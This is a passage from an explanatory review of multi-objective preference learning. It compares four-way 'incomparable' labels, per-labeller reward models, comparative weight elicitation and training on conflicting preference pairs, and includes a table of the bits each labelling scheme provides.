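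Mixed weights are harder for people to use, because "speed counts 0.7" means nothing unless they know how many minutes make a point of speed and how many hard stops make a point of safety. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for language models in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, asking what it would mean for an answer to be 0.6 helpful and 0.4 safe. The labeller in the experiments by Mu and colleagues didn't have this problem because it was a program that calculated the weighted sums from the true rewards.

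In their driving experiment, a car on a three-lane highway had to go fast, keep to the right-hand lane and avoid collisions. They trained it in five runs of 200,000 steps each. The method outperformed the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards, in both average score over random weightings and hypervolume. The learned reward may have been easier to train on, since the algorithm with the true rewards improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. The labels can't have contained more information than the true rewards, because the program derived them from those rewards. On three standard test problems, the two had similar average scores, but the version with learned rewards had a lower hypervolume on the resource-gathering task.

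### Several labellers with different aims

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate reward model to each labeller, because people may be qualified to judge different things. Anyone can see whether a robot has put an object in the right place, but it may take an expert to judge whether its grip will wear out the machinery. Drago and colleagues class this as feedback on separate objectives, although a labeller in *LEMUR* may care about a mixture of them. Each question states a weighting close to the labeller's own, and small variations in the weighting between questions help the method learn the parts of the mixture. The method then trains a set of policies, each of which weights the labellers differently.

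The main tests used two simulated labellers with conflicting aims on four control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft gently while saving fuel. Agents that pooled the two labellers' answers into one reward model, or averaged two separate models, made little progress. But Adikari and colleagues scored each method by the policy that served each labeller best, which puts any method with only one policy at a disadvantage.

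A fairer comparison is with the method by Mu and colleagues, which also produced six policies but learned from the pooled answers as if one person had given them. Keeping the labellers separate clearly helped on one of the four tasks, a hopping task, where LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million against 2.27 million. On the other three, the two methods' hypervolumes were within one standard deviation. LEMUR's policies were on average more evenly spread on all four tasks.

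In a small test, two members of the research team compared videos of a running robot. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs in under 30 minutes. Training on only the first person's answers produced long, bounding strides, and training on only the second's produced a low crouch. This shows that people can give useful answers quickly when they have a single aim in mind, although these labellers already knew the task and the method.

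### When the objectives are already measurable

Sometimes nobody needs to learn the objectives. A car can time its trips and count its hard stops, so the only unknown is how much a particular passenger cares about each. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each user has fixed weights but can't state them as numbers. The user compares two policies and either picks one or answers "indistinguishable", which means the policies' weighted values differ by less than a small threshold.

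The method estimates how much one policy is worth to the user relative to another, then solves for the weights. Suppose speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w. If B is worth 4/3 as much as A, then

4/3 × (4w + 1 − w) = 2w + 3(1 − w),

which gives w = 1/3. The ratio has a concrete meaning because Shao and colleagues also assume an option of doing nothing, worth zero on every objective. A passenger with these weights would be equally happy with A for certain or with a 3/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of not travelling.

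Their main results are mathematical. They prove that the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives, so a user with many objectives doesn't have to answer enormously many questions. They also show how to describe a policy to a user as a short list of trips and their probabilities. In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour.

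In this example, driving takes 54 minutes on average, which is less than the subway. A passenger who takes the subway to avoid a possible three-hour drive may care a great deal about time, but the model uses only averages, so it would give speed little weight for this person. It would also be wrong about someone who has no exchange rate, because it treats "indistinguishable" as a near-tie.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) infers hidden weights from plain two-way labels, so the labeller has the easiest task of all. The algorithm takes each policy's score on every objective as given and recovers only the weights, although the paper describes it as recovering a hidden vector of rewards. The labels alone could not identify the objectives, because these labels depend only on the weighted sum, and infinitely many sets of objectives have the same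 sum.

They tested it on a simulated thermostat that balanced energy efficiency against comfort. In each of 20 runs, they generated 60 random policies and a simulated labeller compared them in pairs. The true weights were 0.3 for energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. With the estimated weights, a point of energy efficiency is worth 0.30 points of comfort, compared with 0.43 under the true weights.

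In a comparison over ten runs, the method's total error in the weights was 0.136, compared with 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.354 for random weights. Its average error was 0.259 in another set of 15 runs, so the small advantage over logistic regression probably means little. The method's main benefit is that it returns several policies instead of one.

### Training on answers that conflict

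Developers of language models who collect a separate label for each objective can see which pairs have conflicting labels and could remove those pairs. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on a toy problem. Inputs and answers were numbers between 0 and 1, and two reward formulas generated the separate labels for each pair of answers. In one version, for any given input, the first reward rose as the answer increased to 0.25 and then fell, while the second fell throughout. Every answer above 0.25 was therefore worse than 0.25 on both objectives, and the answers from 0 to 0.25 formed the Pareto front.

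When Agnihotri and colleagues used DPO to train only on pairs where the two labels agreed, the resulting policy missed large parts of the front. This is partly because they trained only one policy. Filtering also removes direct comparisons between options on the front, since the objectives always conflict on two different options there, and only a few such comparisons remain because of noisy labels. As when a learner drops incomparable pairs, the remaining data give almost no information about how to trade one objective for the other.

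Training on one objective's labels, or on labels from a weighted sum, also missed large parts of the front. It worked better to maximise one reward while keeping the other above a limit, and to vary the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues built a method on this idea and report that it beat other methods on every objective when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on human preference data.

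Keeping the conflicting pairs and treating one answer as better gave the worst results of the options compared in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025). The model did better when it wrote a new answer to the same question and training ranked it above both original answers. Adding the original preference back made the results worse again.

For the car, the equivalent is to replace A and B with a trip that takes 20 minutes and brakes gently throughout. This is a good solution if such a trip exists. A language model may often be able to improve on both answers, because neither is the best it could write. But if A and B are already on the Pareto front, there is no better trip, and the conflict remains.

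Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the pairs and deal with the conflict during training. At each step, different objectives are improved by different changes to the model, and adding these changes together can improve one objective at the expense of another. Their method adjusts the combined change to reduce such conflicts while still respecting the weights the user chose. On summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, it achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods.

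The share of pairs that conflict doesn't reliably show how hard the trade-off is. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often two reward models, one for each objective, ranked a pair of answers in the same order. In dialogue they systematically disagreed, so improving one objective usually made the other worse. In summarisation they agreed about half the time, as they would for unrelated objectives, so about half the pairs of answers were conflicts. Yet for one pair of objectives, the paper's method produced nearly identical summaries whatever weights it was given. A model can often improve on two unrelated objectives at once, so a dataset with many ∥ labels may come from a task where one policy does well on every objective.

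### Is one label less work?

The four-way label has the advantage of requiring little from the labeller, who gives one answer per pair and doesn't have to score the objectives or apply anyone else's weights. Drago and colleagues call this the most general way to collect comparisons, because it imposes no additional structure on the labeller. They also argue, correctly, that stated weights and per-objective questions in effect turn the problem back into single-objective ones, but this is also why those questions are easier to learn from.

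The four-way label needs more structure than this suggests. Drago and colleagues assume that the number of objectives is known, and they expect the designer to tell the labeller what the objectives are. A designer who has explained that trips should be judged on speed and safety could just as easily ask about each one separately. The labeller already has to consider the objectives separately to notice that they conflict, so much of the extra work in asking about each one is recording the answers.

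Some of the saving is real, however, because once one objective favours A and another favours B, a labeller who judges by dominance can answer ∥ without considering the rest. If each of five objectives is equally likely to favour either trip, independently of the others, the labeller needs to check fewer than three on average.

But this shortcut also reduces the information in the label. We measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For the table, we assume that the labeller makes no mistakes, no trips tie on any objective, and all patterns of wins and losses are equally common.

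| Objectives | Bits from one four-way label | Bits from one answer per objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5 |

With two objectives, a four-way label provides 1.5 bits of information per answer, while separate questions provide 1 bit. With three, the two methods provide about the same amount, and with five, the four-way label provides far less because nearly every pair gets the same label. These figures would change if the objectives tended to rise and fall together, because the separate answers would then repeat each other. The four-way label is still most attractive with two objectives, where it also leaves the least about them unknown.

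People may also find narrower questions easier. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) argues that it is harder to say which of two essays is better overall than which is clearer or more original. This seems plausible, but the paper supports it with examples, not measurements. Its method estimates the weight of each objective from how often people mention it in their preferences. That could go wrong if many pairs in the dataset differ in speed and few differ in safety, because people would then mention speed more often even if they cared more about safety.

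Stronger evidence supports asking people to compare options instead of scoring them. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) cites research that found comparisons easier to give and usually more consistent over time. This is a reason to avoid numerical scores, but it doesn't favour either the four-way label or separate questions, since both are comparisons.

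A designer could also combine four-way labels with separate questions about each objective. With three objectives, exact four-way label probabilities determine everything except an angle of rotation, a possible reflection and the scale of the conflict. Asking separate questions about a small sample of pairs might be enough to determine those three. The number of unknown angles rises to three with four objectives and six with five, so problems with more objectives would need more of these questions. None of the methods described here uses this combination.

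None of these studies offered people an "incomparable" label either. The nearest cases are the incomparable clips that Christiano and colleagues dropped and the broader "I don't know" answer in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment. So there is no direct evidence that four-way labels save effort. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same pairs of trips and asking one group for a four-way label and the other for an answer on each objective. It would then compare how long each group took and how well the learned rewards predicted their later choices.
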